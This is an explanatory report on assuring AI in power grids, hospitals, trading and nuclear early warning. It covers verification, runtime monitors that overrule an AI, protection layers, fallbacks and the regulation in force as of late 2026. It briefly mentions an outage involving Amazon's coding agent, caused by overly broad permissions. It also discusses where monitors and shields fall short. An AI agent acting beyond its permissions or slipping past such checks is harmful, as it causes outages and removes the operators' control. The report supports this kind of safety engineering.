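A good result at one site is weak evidence that a system will work well at another. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. The different alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model at Michigan and Emory showed that AI has this problem too. Each new site therefore needs its own trial. A hospital needs roughly 250 critically ill patients to measure a miss rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. If it sees 45 such patients a month, the trial would take five or six months.

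The safest way to collect these cases is silent running, in which the new software processes live data alongside the old system but nobody acts on the new software's output. For triage, the hospital can compare both rankings with what later happened to each patient. It should check the cases where the two systems agree as well as those where they differ, since both may miss the same patients.

Silent running is less informative for closed-loop control. If software proposes to open a breaker and the operator leaves it closed, nobody learns how the grid would have responded, and engineers still have to simulate the response. A silent trial also can't show how staff will react to the software's advice, so a hospital would need a second, closely supervised trial in which nurses see the recommendations.

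After launch, engineers have to watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or in what the data mean. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists drift among the problems of verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and the lack of a specification written in advance.

The quickest check is to compare this week's inputs with the training data, which would soon reveal a broken sensor or an influx of older patients. But it would miss the virus in the earlier pandemic example, because infected patients look like ordinary ones until they collapse. The error would show up only in their outcomes, after some people had already been harmed. For loans, the outcomes may take years to arrive.

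### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can use formal verification to calculate, with proof, the worst output a neural network could produce for any input within a stated range, rather than testing only a sample of inputs. Researchers have tried this on networks that estimate optimal power flow, the cheapest safe output for each generator.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, obtained the first such guarantees. Their neural networks had three layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its value on, so they could treat it as a switch and search systematically for the worst case. They covered grids of up to 300 buses, with each customer's demand between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

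The true worst violations of generator and line limits were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst found in the 100,000 cases sampled for each grid. On a 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, but the true worst was 510.8 MW, so testing on the samples alone would have missed nearly all of the possible overload. On a 57-bus grid, however, a proof showed that no demand within the range considered could overload any line.

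Venzke and colleagues found that the worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range. On three grids, when they cut eight percentage points from each end of the range, every worst case they measured shrank to less than a fifth of its original size. Developers can therefore make a neural network safer by training it on a wider range of demand than they will let it handle.

These proofs used a simplified model of the grid that assumes constant voltage, so they could not have covered the voltage problem that blacked out Spain. Proofs that use the full equations are much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) reports that an earlier exact method could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

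In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues handled the full equations on grids of up to 793 buses by calculating a ceiling on the worst case instead of its exact value. They also penalised a high ceiling during training, which on the largest grid cut the ceiling for voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage, too loose to be meaningful, to 0.35 times.

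On a 400 kV line, a violation at the ceiling of 0.35 would put the voltage 140 kV beyond the permitted range. The worst violation in Giraud and colleagues' 5,000 test cases was 0.05, or 20 kV, so the true worst case lies between 20 and 140 kV. They acknowledge that the ceiling may still be too high for widespread use.

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. They searched for conditions in which those choices would leave the most electricity demand unmet. In all 12 combinations of grid and network, the search found a worse case than 100 random samples did, by between 15% and 260% in the most realistic model. It worked on networks with almost ten million parameters, but on grids of no more than 118 buses (connection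 points). The search can find dangerous conditions, but it can't guarantee safety because worse ones may exist that it didn't find.

Even a perfect proof covers only the conditions that engineers wrote down. A record freeze could push demand above the range the proof covers. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed grid layout, but the layout changes whenever a line fails. A proof that the software never disconnects a listed hospital would not protect a hospital missing from the list. For a language model that ranks patients, engineers cannot even state what to prove, because nobody has a mathematical definition of the right answer.

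### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdown controls. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), it applies to nearly everything except aircraft electronics and medical equipment, so it would not normally cover hospital triage software. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are target limits on how often a safety function may fail. The table combines these limits with the rule of three.

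| Level | Failures allowed each time the function is needed | Clean trials to support this | Failures allowed per hour, if it runs continuously | Clean running to support this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

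If the load-shedding AI in the earlier example had to meet SIL 3, its owners would need to test it in 3,000 independent power shortages, far more than any city has had.

The standard therefore relies heavily on development practices, which become stricter at each higher level. It also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the standard describes such reliability as hard to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following a level's practices proves about the finished system.

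Those practices also assume that programmers can trace each function back to a written requirement, which they can't do for a trained neural network. The ISO/IEC report deals with this by sorting AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and check it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that make up the difference.
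- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

A small network with proven limits might qualify for class II. A large language model that operated breakers would probably be in class III.

The 2024 report gives guidance, not requirements. Binding requirements are being drafted for the next edition of IEC 61508, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The 2010 edition is still in force. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I, and includes class II only if developers also meet the requirements of a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. According to BSI, the draft scope of the part on software also refers to class III, so it is uncertain how the final edition will treat that class.

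TS 22440 was unfinished in 2026, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of its third part that April. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions (BSI). Of these, a conventional guard is the easiest to justify today, because engineers can assess it under the existing standard.

### Writing the whole argument down

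A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. For the load-shedding AI, the main claim might be that version 4 will not leave any hospital in this city without power for more than a minute. The company would support it with smaller claims, for example that the hospital list is correct, that the generators start and that operators can take over in time. Each would need its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis, a proof or a test record. The main claim names the version and the city because a new version or a second city would need a new argument.

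Doubts about the evidence often matter more than the test results. Suppose tests support a failure rate of one in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the simulator was badly wrong and the true rate is one in 100. The overall chance of failure is then:

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0006, or about one in 1,700

Running ten times as many tests on the same simulator would barely reduce doubt about whether the simulator matches reality. Checking it against real events would help much more. Littlewood and Strigini say that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, they would emphasize this kind of doubt more.

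If the safety case falls short, the owners can narrow the claim, for instance by limiting the software to giving advice. They can also accept a higher risk for the first years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is a social and political decision, and that nobody should disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

A safety case can also become paperwork for a decision that managers have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The accident did not involve AI. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years.

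## Which designs keep an AI error from becoming a disaster?

Testing can't rule out rare errors, so engineers also limit the damage an error can do. In the best-developed design, an AI controls a system only within limits that a much simpler program enforces. Engineers can also add several safeguards that don't share a weakness. Both approaches work best for machinery that has a safe state to return to. They fit hospitals and markets less well, and nuclear early warning worst.

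### A simple program that can overrule the AI

Engineers call the first design runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the system runs. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works:

1. A primary controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. Nobody has to prove that this controller is safe.
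2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. A switching rule lets the action through if the system could still recover from that state.
4. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over and carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have usually verified in advance.

The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, which may be long before the system breaks any limit. For example, a car that hasn't hit a wall may already be too close to stop. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed at a distance of *d* metres from the wall is √(2 × 8 × *d*) metres per second, or about 100 km/h at 50 metres. If the backup needs half a second to take over, that speed drops to about 88 km/h, so a slower backup means tighter limits on the AI.

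The water company in the earlier example set its limit too low. Suppose its tank holds 1,000 cubic metres. During a large fire, the town draws 300 cubic metres an hour for three hours, while the pumps at full power add 100 an hour. The tank loses 600 cubic metres, so the monitor has to start the pumps before the level falls below 60%, and a little sooner in case the gauge is wrong. If the fire began with the tank at the company's limit of 30%, the tank would be empty in an hour and a half. With the higher limit, the company has to buy more electricity in the evening, when it is expensive. Someone also has to consider fires when setting the limit, because the monitor enforces only the limits that people give it.

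Runtime assurance suits AI because engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again each time a vendor retrains the model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance if a checker tests its plans while the system runs, though the checker itself must be correct.

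Hobbs and colleagues note that this design adds parts that can fail, and that abrupt switching between controllers can wear out equipment. The design also limits the AI to states from which engineers can show that the backup will recover the system. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to expand that set of states by switching between several backups.

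### The F-16 that saved its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then an automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No AI was involved, but the design was the same, with the pilot as the primary controller and the automatic system as the backup.

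Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of an automatic system to keep aircraft from hitting the ground ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do so if it took control unnecessarily even once. The designers therefore aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

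Few infrastructure operators could work with so small a margin. The F-16's computer had a detailed map of the terrain and a good model of how the aircraft flies. A grid monitor has patchier data, so it needs a wider margin and will interrupt the AI more often.

### A shield for a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety "shield" on a small simulated grid. The shield simulated each action that a reinforcement learning controller proposed and blocked any that would overload a line. In normal conditions, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps out of 200 without the shield and 188 with it. When a line failed, the grid typically stopped running within 50 steps if the controller had no shield. A version that combined the shield with longer-term planning consistently lasted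 the full 200.

The results don't support Malik's argument that the shield enforces safety however good or bad the controller is. A baseline called "Random Safe", apparently random actions behind the same shield, lasted only 102 steps. The shield checked only a short way ahead, so a controller could lead the grid into trouble through a series of actions that each passed. It checked for overloaded lines and for parts of the grid becoming cut off, but not for high voltage, so it would not have stopped a cascade like Spain's.

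### Layers that fail separately

Chemical plants rely on several independent protection layers, each of which can prevent an accident if the others fail. Engineers estimate the layers' combined effect by multiplying their probabilities of failure.

Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a gas pipe and makes a dangerous error once in ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the problem once in 10 times, a mechanical relief valve fails once in 100 times, and an automatic trip that shuts down the compressor also fails once in 100 times. The expected number of disasters a year is:

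0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million years

If the AI's error comes from a faulty pressure sensor and the trip reads the same sensor, the trip will register normal pressure and do nothing.

| Layers that read the faulty sensor | Expected frequency of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| The trip | Once in 10,000 years |
| The trip and the operator's alarm | Once in 1,000 years |

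Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies this rule to a fuel tank like those at Buncefield, an English depot that exploded in 2005 (without AI). If the level gauge fails, an alarm that relies on it gives no protection. Chambers also adds together all the ways the accident could start, which in his example are five ways a tank could overfill. An engineer who considered only the worst of them would add a safeguard that fails one time in 60, but all five together require one that fails no more than about one time in 220. An AI can probably go wrong in far more than five ways, and nobody has a complete list.

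A safety layer's failure rate also has to include the chance that someone has disabled it. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that relief valves failed 0.1–2% of the time in several companies' studies. But 1–4% of the time, workers had cut off the relief valve by leaving a nearby valve closed, though it was tagged to stay open. The software equivalent is a monitor that an engineer turns off for maintenance and forgets to restart, as happened at the Ohio region's grid coordinator in 2003.

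People count as a layer only if the company tests how they respond. Bridges and colleagues find that most companies they work with test their equipment but not how staff respond to critical alarms. The researchers also count each work team only once, so a second operator on the same shift does not count as another layer.

These calculations are accurate only to about a factor of ten, and Britain's workplace safety regulator considers the method poorly suited to complex systems (HSE, 2016). For AI, the rate of the first error is also usually a guess. The method is still useful for finding a shared sensor, which engineers can fix without knowing any of the rates.

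### Slower actions, fewer permissions, smaller releases

Limiting how fast an AI can act gives people time to notice a mistake. If an AI can change the output of power plants by at most 50 MW a minute and operators need ten minutes to spot an error, the error can't exceed 500 MW by the time they spot it. But the limit also makes the AI too slow to make up for the sudden failure of a 1,000 MW plant, so conventional equipment has to cover that.

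An AI agent's mistakes can do less harm if it has only the permissions its task needs. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) separates the permissions for reading documents, running code and changing a study's assumptions. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant whose rules are enforced by a program outside the language model, so a mistake by the model can't override them. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the industrial network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. These limits make agents less useful because staff have to do or approve more of the work. Staff will be tempted to grant broad permissions to save time, and Amazon said that overly broad permissions caused an outage involving its coding agent.

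Staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach. CISA and its partners advise operators to try an AI system on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then on live ones. A vendor can also update a few sites before the rest.

In the invented triage example, an update raised the miss rate from 20% to 25%, and detecting that change takes data on about 420 critical patients. Suppose the hospitals pool their data and need two weeks to learn what happened to each patient.

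| Release | Days until hospitals detect the problem | Extra missed patients by then |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 hospitals at once | 15 | About 550 |
| 25 hospitals first | 25 | About 50 |

Waiting can also harm patients. If the update had instead cut the miss rate to 15%, the 25-day delay at the other 475 hospitals would have led to about 900 more missed patients. Staging still makes sense for triage because a good update can lower a 20% miss rate by at most 20 percentage points, while a disastrous one could raise it by 80. The right delay also depends on the kind of fault. People notice within minutes when an update crashes computers, as CrowdStrike's did, so even an hour's delay would help a lot, but no practical delay would show how a triage model would perform with a virus that doesn't exist yet.

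### Backups that are really different

A second copy of the same software protects against a broken computer but not against a fault in the software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives several examples, none involving AI. On the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the backup navigation computer shut down, and the identical main computer shut down moments later for the same reason. In June 2020, all three main flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost together as it landed, and the crew stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. There was no other known case of the problem in more than 8.7 million flights with that software.

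Having separate teams write versions of the same program gives less protection than one might expect. In one experiment, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than they would have by chance. A later study of more than 36,000 programs found that the benefit of combining different versions shrank as each version became more reliable. Separate teams also don't protect against wrong requirements, since every version will then be wrong too.

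Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so the best backup for one is probably a different kind of system that reads different sensors. This requires building and maintaining two systems and training staff on both. An older version of the software can be a cheaper fallback if the new version only improved performance, but not if the new version fixed a safety problem. At Knight Capital, going back to the old software spread the fault.

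Sometimes the best choice is not to use AI. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would work, and CISA and its partners tell operators to consider established tools first. A simple regulator may well be enough to control voltage. But in triage, going without AI could lead to more deaths if the encouraging early results hold up.

### When switching off makes things worse

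Switching off an AI transfers its work to other software or to people, often when they are least able to take it on. Suppose the nurses in an emergency department can assess 30 patients an hour with AI advice and 20 without it. On a normal day, 15 patients arrive each hour, so switching off the AI causes no delay. In an epidemic, 28 arrive each hour, so without the AI the queue grows by eight an hour and reaches 48 after six hours. If the AI is misjudging only patients with one set of symptoms, the hospital might do better to leave it on and have nurses assess those patients without its advice.

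A switch also has to work in time. The immediate dangers listed in *SoK* (2026), a review of AI-related security risks in infrastructure, include unreliable handovers, late overrides and actions too fast for operators to follow. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let AI act alone on tasks for which people are too slow, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, and put people in command during an unexpected crisis. They acknowledge that stress and too much information also impair people's judgement in a crisis. People would therefore take over when their judgement is likely to be at its worst.

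A good fallback is usually a series of steps. For power grids, *Assured autonomy* (2025) suggests starting with a cautious change in power plant output, followed by automatic protection and, as a last resort, cutting off some customers. CISA and its partners advise owners to decide in advance how badly an AI has to perform before older automation or manual control replaces it.

Owners also need a rule for switching the AI back on. If it regains control as soon as the readings improve, it may repeat its mistake, and control could pass back and forth every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a person to check the system first, though the system then runs without AI for longer.

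Staff can't take over work that they never practise, but drills can harm patients. Suppose a hospital turns off its triage AI for one day a month, and the AI normally catches an extra 4.3% of critical patients, the improvement that Taylor and colleagues observed. A hospital that sees 1.5 critical patients a day would miss one more patient about every 16 months. Across 500 such hospitals, that is nearly 400 a year. It is safer for nurses to practise by choosing a triage level themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes a little time with each patient, but it keeps up their skills and lets the hospital see how often they disagree with the software.

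### How the designs fit the four sectors

Power grids suit these designs best. In the earlier scenario, a controller let the voltage climb to just below the legal limit. Suppose generators start to disconnect at 435 kV, the voltage is rising by 1 kV a minute, and staff need ten minutes to connect the equipment that lowers it. The monitor would have to step in by 425 kV. If automatic equipment could do this in one minute, the AI could safely run the grid up to 434 kV, minus a margin for error. But the engineers would have to know that rising voltage was the danger. If the voltage rose by 1 kV a second, only automatic equipment could stop it.

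In a hospital, a fixed rule could stop the software from giving a low priority to anyone with dangerously low blood oxygen. The rule wouldn't catch patients with the invented pandemic virus, because their readings are normal when they arrive. An hourly check of everyone in the waiting room would catch some of them as they got worse, and it wouldn't depend on the software's first ranking. With 60 people waiting and three minutes per check, this would take three nurses working full-time. Triage also has no safe fallback equivalent to stopping the car. If the software moved every doubtful patient up to level 2, the most urgent would wait behind the others.

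A speed limit is easy to set for trading software. The fund group whose sale helped set off the 2010 flash crash sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. A limit of 250 a minute would have spread the sale over five hours, however much trading volume rose. But if 100 funds each sold 250 a minute, the market would still have to absorb 25,000 a minute, and no single firm's monitor would detect a problem. Trading halts apply to the whole market, but only for exchange-traded assets. A backup system also has no safe action to take, because a fund may run out of cash if it stops selling and will push prices down if it continues.

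In nuclear early warning, a backup controller has no clearly safe state to switch to. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle until someone solves the problem. An officer who suspects that the AI merging satellite and radar data is wrong has no such option. Acting on a false alarm could start a war, while switching the AI off could hide a real attack or alarm leaders who suddenly have less information. Waiting is the closest thing to a safe state, but only for a country whose weapons would survive an attack.

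Independent layers are more useful in nuclear early warning. Officers could keep a display of the original radar data that bypasses the AI, and use it every day so that they can still read it in a crisis. If they had to switch the AI off, they would lose some speed and detail but still have a display they trusted. The armed forces would have to keep paying for the older display and the people who can read it, even after years in which the AI had seemed to make both unnecessary.

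## What do laws and regulators require?

As of December 2026, governments have published plenty of advice about AI in critical infrastructure but very few binding rules specific to it. The European Union has passed the most important ones, but they don't apply until December 2027. Until then, operators mainly have to follow older rules for medical devices, power grids and financial firms. Most of those rules require a report only after visible harm, so they work much better for a blackout than for a triage model that ranks patients slightly less accurately in 500 hospitals.

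### Advice that nobody has to follow

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It sets out four principles for owners: understand AI's particular risks, consider whether AI is the right tool, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fallbacks. The closest it comes to a prohibition is the statement that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. But all actions taken under the guidance are voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

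Some of the advice would make good law. CISA and its partners want owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and log their inputs and outputs. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If the law required such warnings, a utility could learn about a fault found at another company's plant before its own plant failed. For now, a utility has to negotiate for them in its contract, and a small water company has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

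The guidance is less convincing in its worked example, an AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. Rating a generator as healthy just before it fails would be more dangerous. The example does require reliable detection, but an owner who copied its list of risks would omit this error.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a broader, voluntary framework in November 2024 that divides responsibilities among five groups, including AI developers and infrastructure owners. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required federal agencies to assess AI risks in their sectors. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, a 2026 opinion article by the former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank, still treats the framework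 as a foundation for future rules. She reports that DHS was still working on its guidance for assessing risk, which government auditors had criticised in 2024.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out a plan for a version specific to critical infrastructure. One proposed use is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). This would be a good fallback, but NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the infrastructure version yet, and companies could ignore the final one.

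### What the EU will require, and when

The main duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and monitor each system after sale. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. This may be hard to achieve through design, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI critically followed errors planted in its advice. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

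| AI system | When the high-risk rules start |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Trading algorithms | Not on the high-risk list |
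| Military systems, including nuclear early warning | Exempt |

The rules in the first three rows would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By then, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

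The same regulation redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. The provider decides the intended purpose, and the regulation's introduction says that software meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function.

The water company's software in the earlier example might not meet either part of this definition. Its purpose was to cut the electricity bill, not to prevent risks. It also never malfunctioned, because it let the tank run down as the specification allowed. A court might interpret "failure" more broadly, but the wording fits a broken component much better than a bad objective.

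Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A triage model that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to improve an old model, even if the patient population has changed since the model was trained. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

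The reporting duty may be the most useful part of the Act. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends after 16 hours might not count as irreversible, though any deaths would still have to be reported. The duty formally began in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed, so the duty probably doesn't apply to any system yet.

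A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, already requires many power companies, hospitals and cloud providers to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. It covers accidents as well as attacks, so an AI error that shut down a hospital's computers would probably count. But if the AI ranked patients wrongly while the computers kept running, probably nobody would notice in time.

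### Would hospitals have to report a worse triage model?

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from US medical device rules. One condition is that a doctor or nurse can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The exemption therefore relies heavily on human review, which often fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated software that predicts sepsis as a device, and it first authorised an AI tool for predicting sepsis in 2024. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA clearance. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some other decision-support tools.

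If the triage software in the 500-hospital example were an FDA-cleared device, the vendor would need new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the FDA had approved a plan for such changes in advance. The clearance process might expose the faulty update if the vendor tested it on enough critically ill patients. After release, the vendor would have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, and hospitals would have 10 working days to report a death. But someone would first have to suspect the software, and no single hospital would have much reason to.

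European rules come closer to requiring someone to find this failure. Under the EU's medical device regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't individually serious if the rise could change the balance of benefits and risks. Great Britain introduced a similar duty in June 2025. A vendor with good data from all 500 hospitals could detect the change within about two weeks. But the duty doesn't require hospitals to trace every patient whom triage ranked too low.

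England also requires vendors and health service organisations to keep a hazard log and a safety case for health software. A hospital that did this properly would have to consider whether an alert threshold copied from another hospital suited its own patients. This improves the chance of finding an unsuitable threshold before anyone gets hurt.

Some of the other failures could fall outside device law. Software that picks patients for extra help based on their predicted costs, as in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, may count as an administrative tool. Chatbots raise a similar problem because a product's legal status depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. A company can say that its chatbot provides information and does not diagnose, even if millions of people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

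### Grid rules that ignore how the software works

Power companies in the United States have to follow NERC's reliability standards, and violations can cost more than $1 million a day. The standards were not designed for software that learns, but they mostly set results that a company must achieve, so an operator has to correct an overload on a line whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network caused it. The table applies US rules to the four invented grid scenarios.

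| Failure | Would anyone have to find it in advance? | Would anyone have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm filter hides the decisive alarm | Probably, through the grid assessment required every 30 minutes | Only if it led to a large loss of supply or another listed event |
| A controller keeps the voltage just below the limit | No, because it breaks no limit | Only after customers or many generators disconnected |
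| An optimiser overloads a line | Yes, operators must monitor lines and correct overloads | Usually not, if they corrected it in time |
| 500,000 cars start charging together | Not by the charging companies, because NERC's standards don't cover home chargers | Only if the grid lost enough supply or customers |

Large power companies must report the loss of at least 300 MW of demand for 15 minutes, and smaller ones must report the loss of at least 200 MW. Both must also report a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control room for 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 might not have counted as a complete loss, because the operators' screens still showed the grid.

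NERC's rules on relays are better suited to learning from mistakes. When a relay operates wrongly, its owner has to look for the cause and plan a correction, even if no customer lost power. This should also apply to a relay that uses a neural network. But the expert quoted by Wilden warned that most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system did. If that's right, they may struggle to find the cause.

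NERC's new data-centre standards deal with AI's electricity demand, not the decisions AI makes. New York has gone further than any other US state in asking utilities about those decisions. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive reports that the commission is worried about misconfiguration, "functional brittleness", hallucinations and attacks. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told the publication that its uses of AI include inspections and spotting equipment problems early.

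The deadline passed in mid-November. A regulator could use an inventory to see how many utilities depend on the same model, though it wouldn't show that a filter had ranked one alarm too low. The commission also plans to judge the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Most of those frameworks are voluntary, so New York could end up making federal agencies' advice mandatory for utilities.

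### Financial rules that check one firm at a time

Trading is the only one of these sectors where a binding rule covered the failure almost exactly. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes, before they reach the market. Knight Capital sent its unwanted orders in 2012. The SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the rule and found that Knight's required annual review of its controls had been inadequate. A legal duty to look for faults does little to prevent accidents if the company does the work badly and the regulator checks only after an accident.

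EU rules on algorithmic trading are more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, check that they can cope with stressed markets, and have a way to cancel all their orders at once. They must also test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. The algorithm used for the large sale in the 2010 flash crash, which sold faster as trading volume rose, should fail such tests if they are realistic.

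But 100 funds using the same model could each pass and still sell at the same time. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors can use to find suppliers that many firms share. The registers don't show whether those firms will make the same trades, and they wouldn't identify funds that had trained similar models on the same public data.

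For lending, US bank supervisors have had guidance on models since 2011. It asks banks to have people independent of the developers challenge each model and compare its predictions with what happened. These checks are sensible, but they wouldn't expose an overoptimistic model in good years. The Federal Reserve's stress tests are more likely to reveal the danger early because they use the Fed's own models to estimate how large banks' loans would perform in a severe recession. If the tests show large losses, a bank has to hold more capital. The tests don't cover most smaller banks or lenders that aren't banks.

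### Binding duties or faster approval?

Ewbank wants DHS to move from guidance to mandatory minimum requirements for AI agents in critical infrastructure. These would include a way for people to override important decisions, a log of every action an agent takes on its own, and isolation to limit the damage from a compromised agent. She would also give the agencies responsible for each sector the authority and money to set their own standards. Her main concern is cyberattacks, but logs and isolation would help with accidents too. Logs would show investigators what the agent did in either case.

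In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton and colleagues argue that the choices made now will shape infrastructure for a long time. They want governments and companies to apply established resilience practices before AI becomes too expensive to remove or fix. They compare this moment to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, creating cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They also think investment in AI is now high enough to cover the cost of resilience measures.

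The comparison with the 1990s is a good argument for fallbacks and separate networks, which are much cheaper to include at the start. It is a weaker argument for making companies wait for a regulator's approval, since a regulator in 1995 would probably not have foreseen most of the later attacks. Pendleton and colleagues also seem to underestimate the risk in finance. They contrast a failure at a utility, which could leave people without power or water, with one at a bank, which might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but many banks making the same lending error could do far more damage.

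By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Delaying the rules without simplifying them could well fail both companies, which still face the future cost, and the public, which gets no protection in the meantime. In *AI for the Grid*, CSIS, another US think tank, expects new AI tools to lower costs and improve reliability, but it also wants policymakers to manage the new risks.

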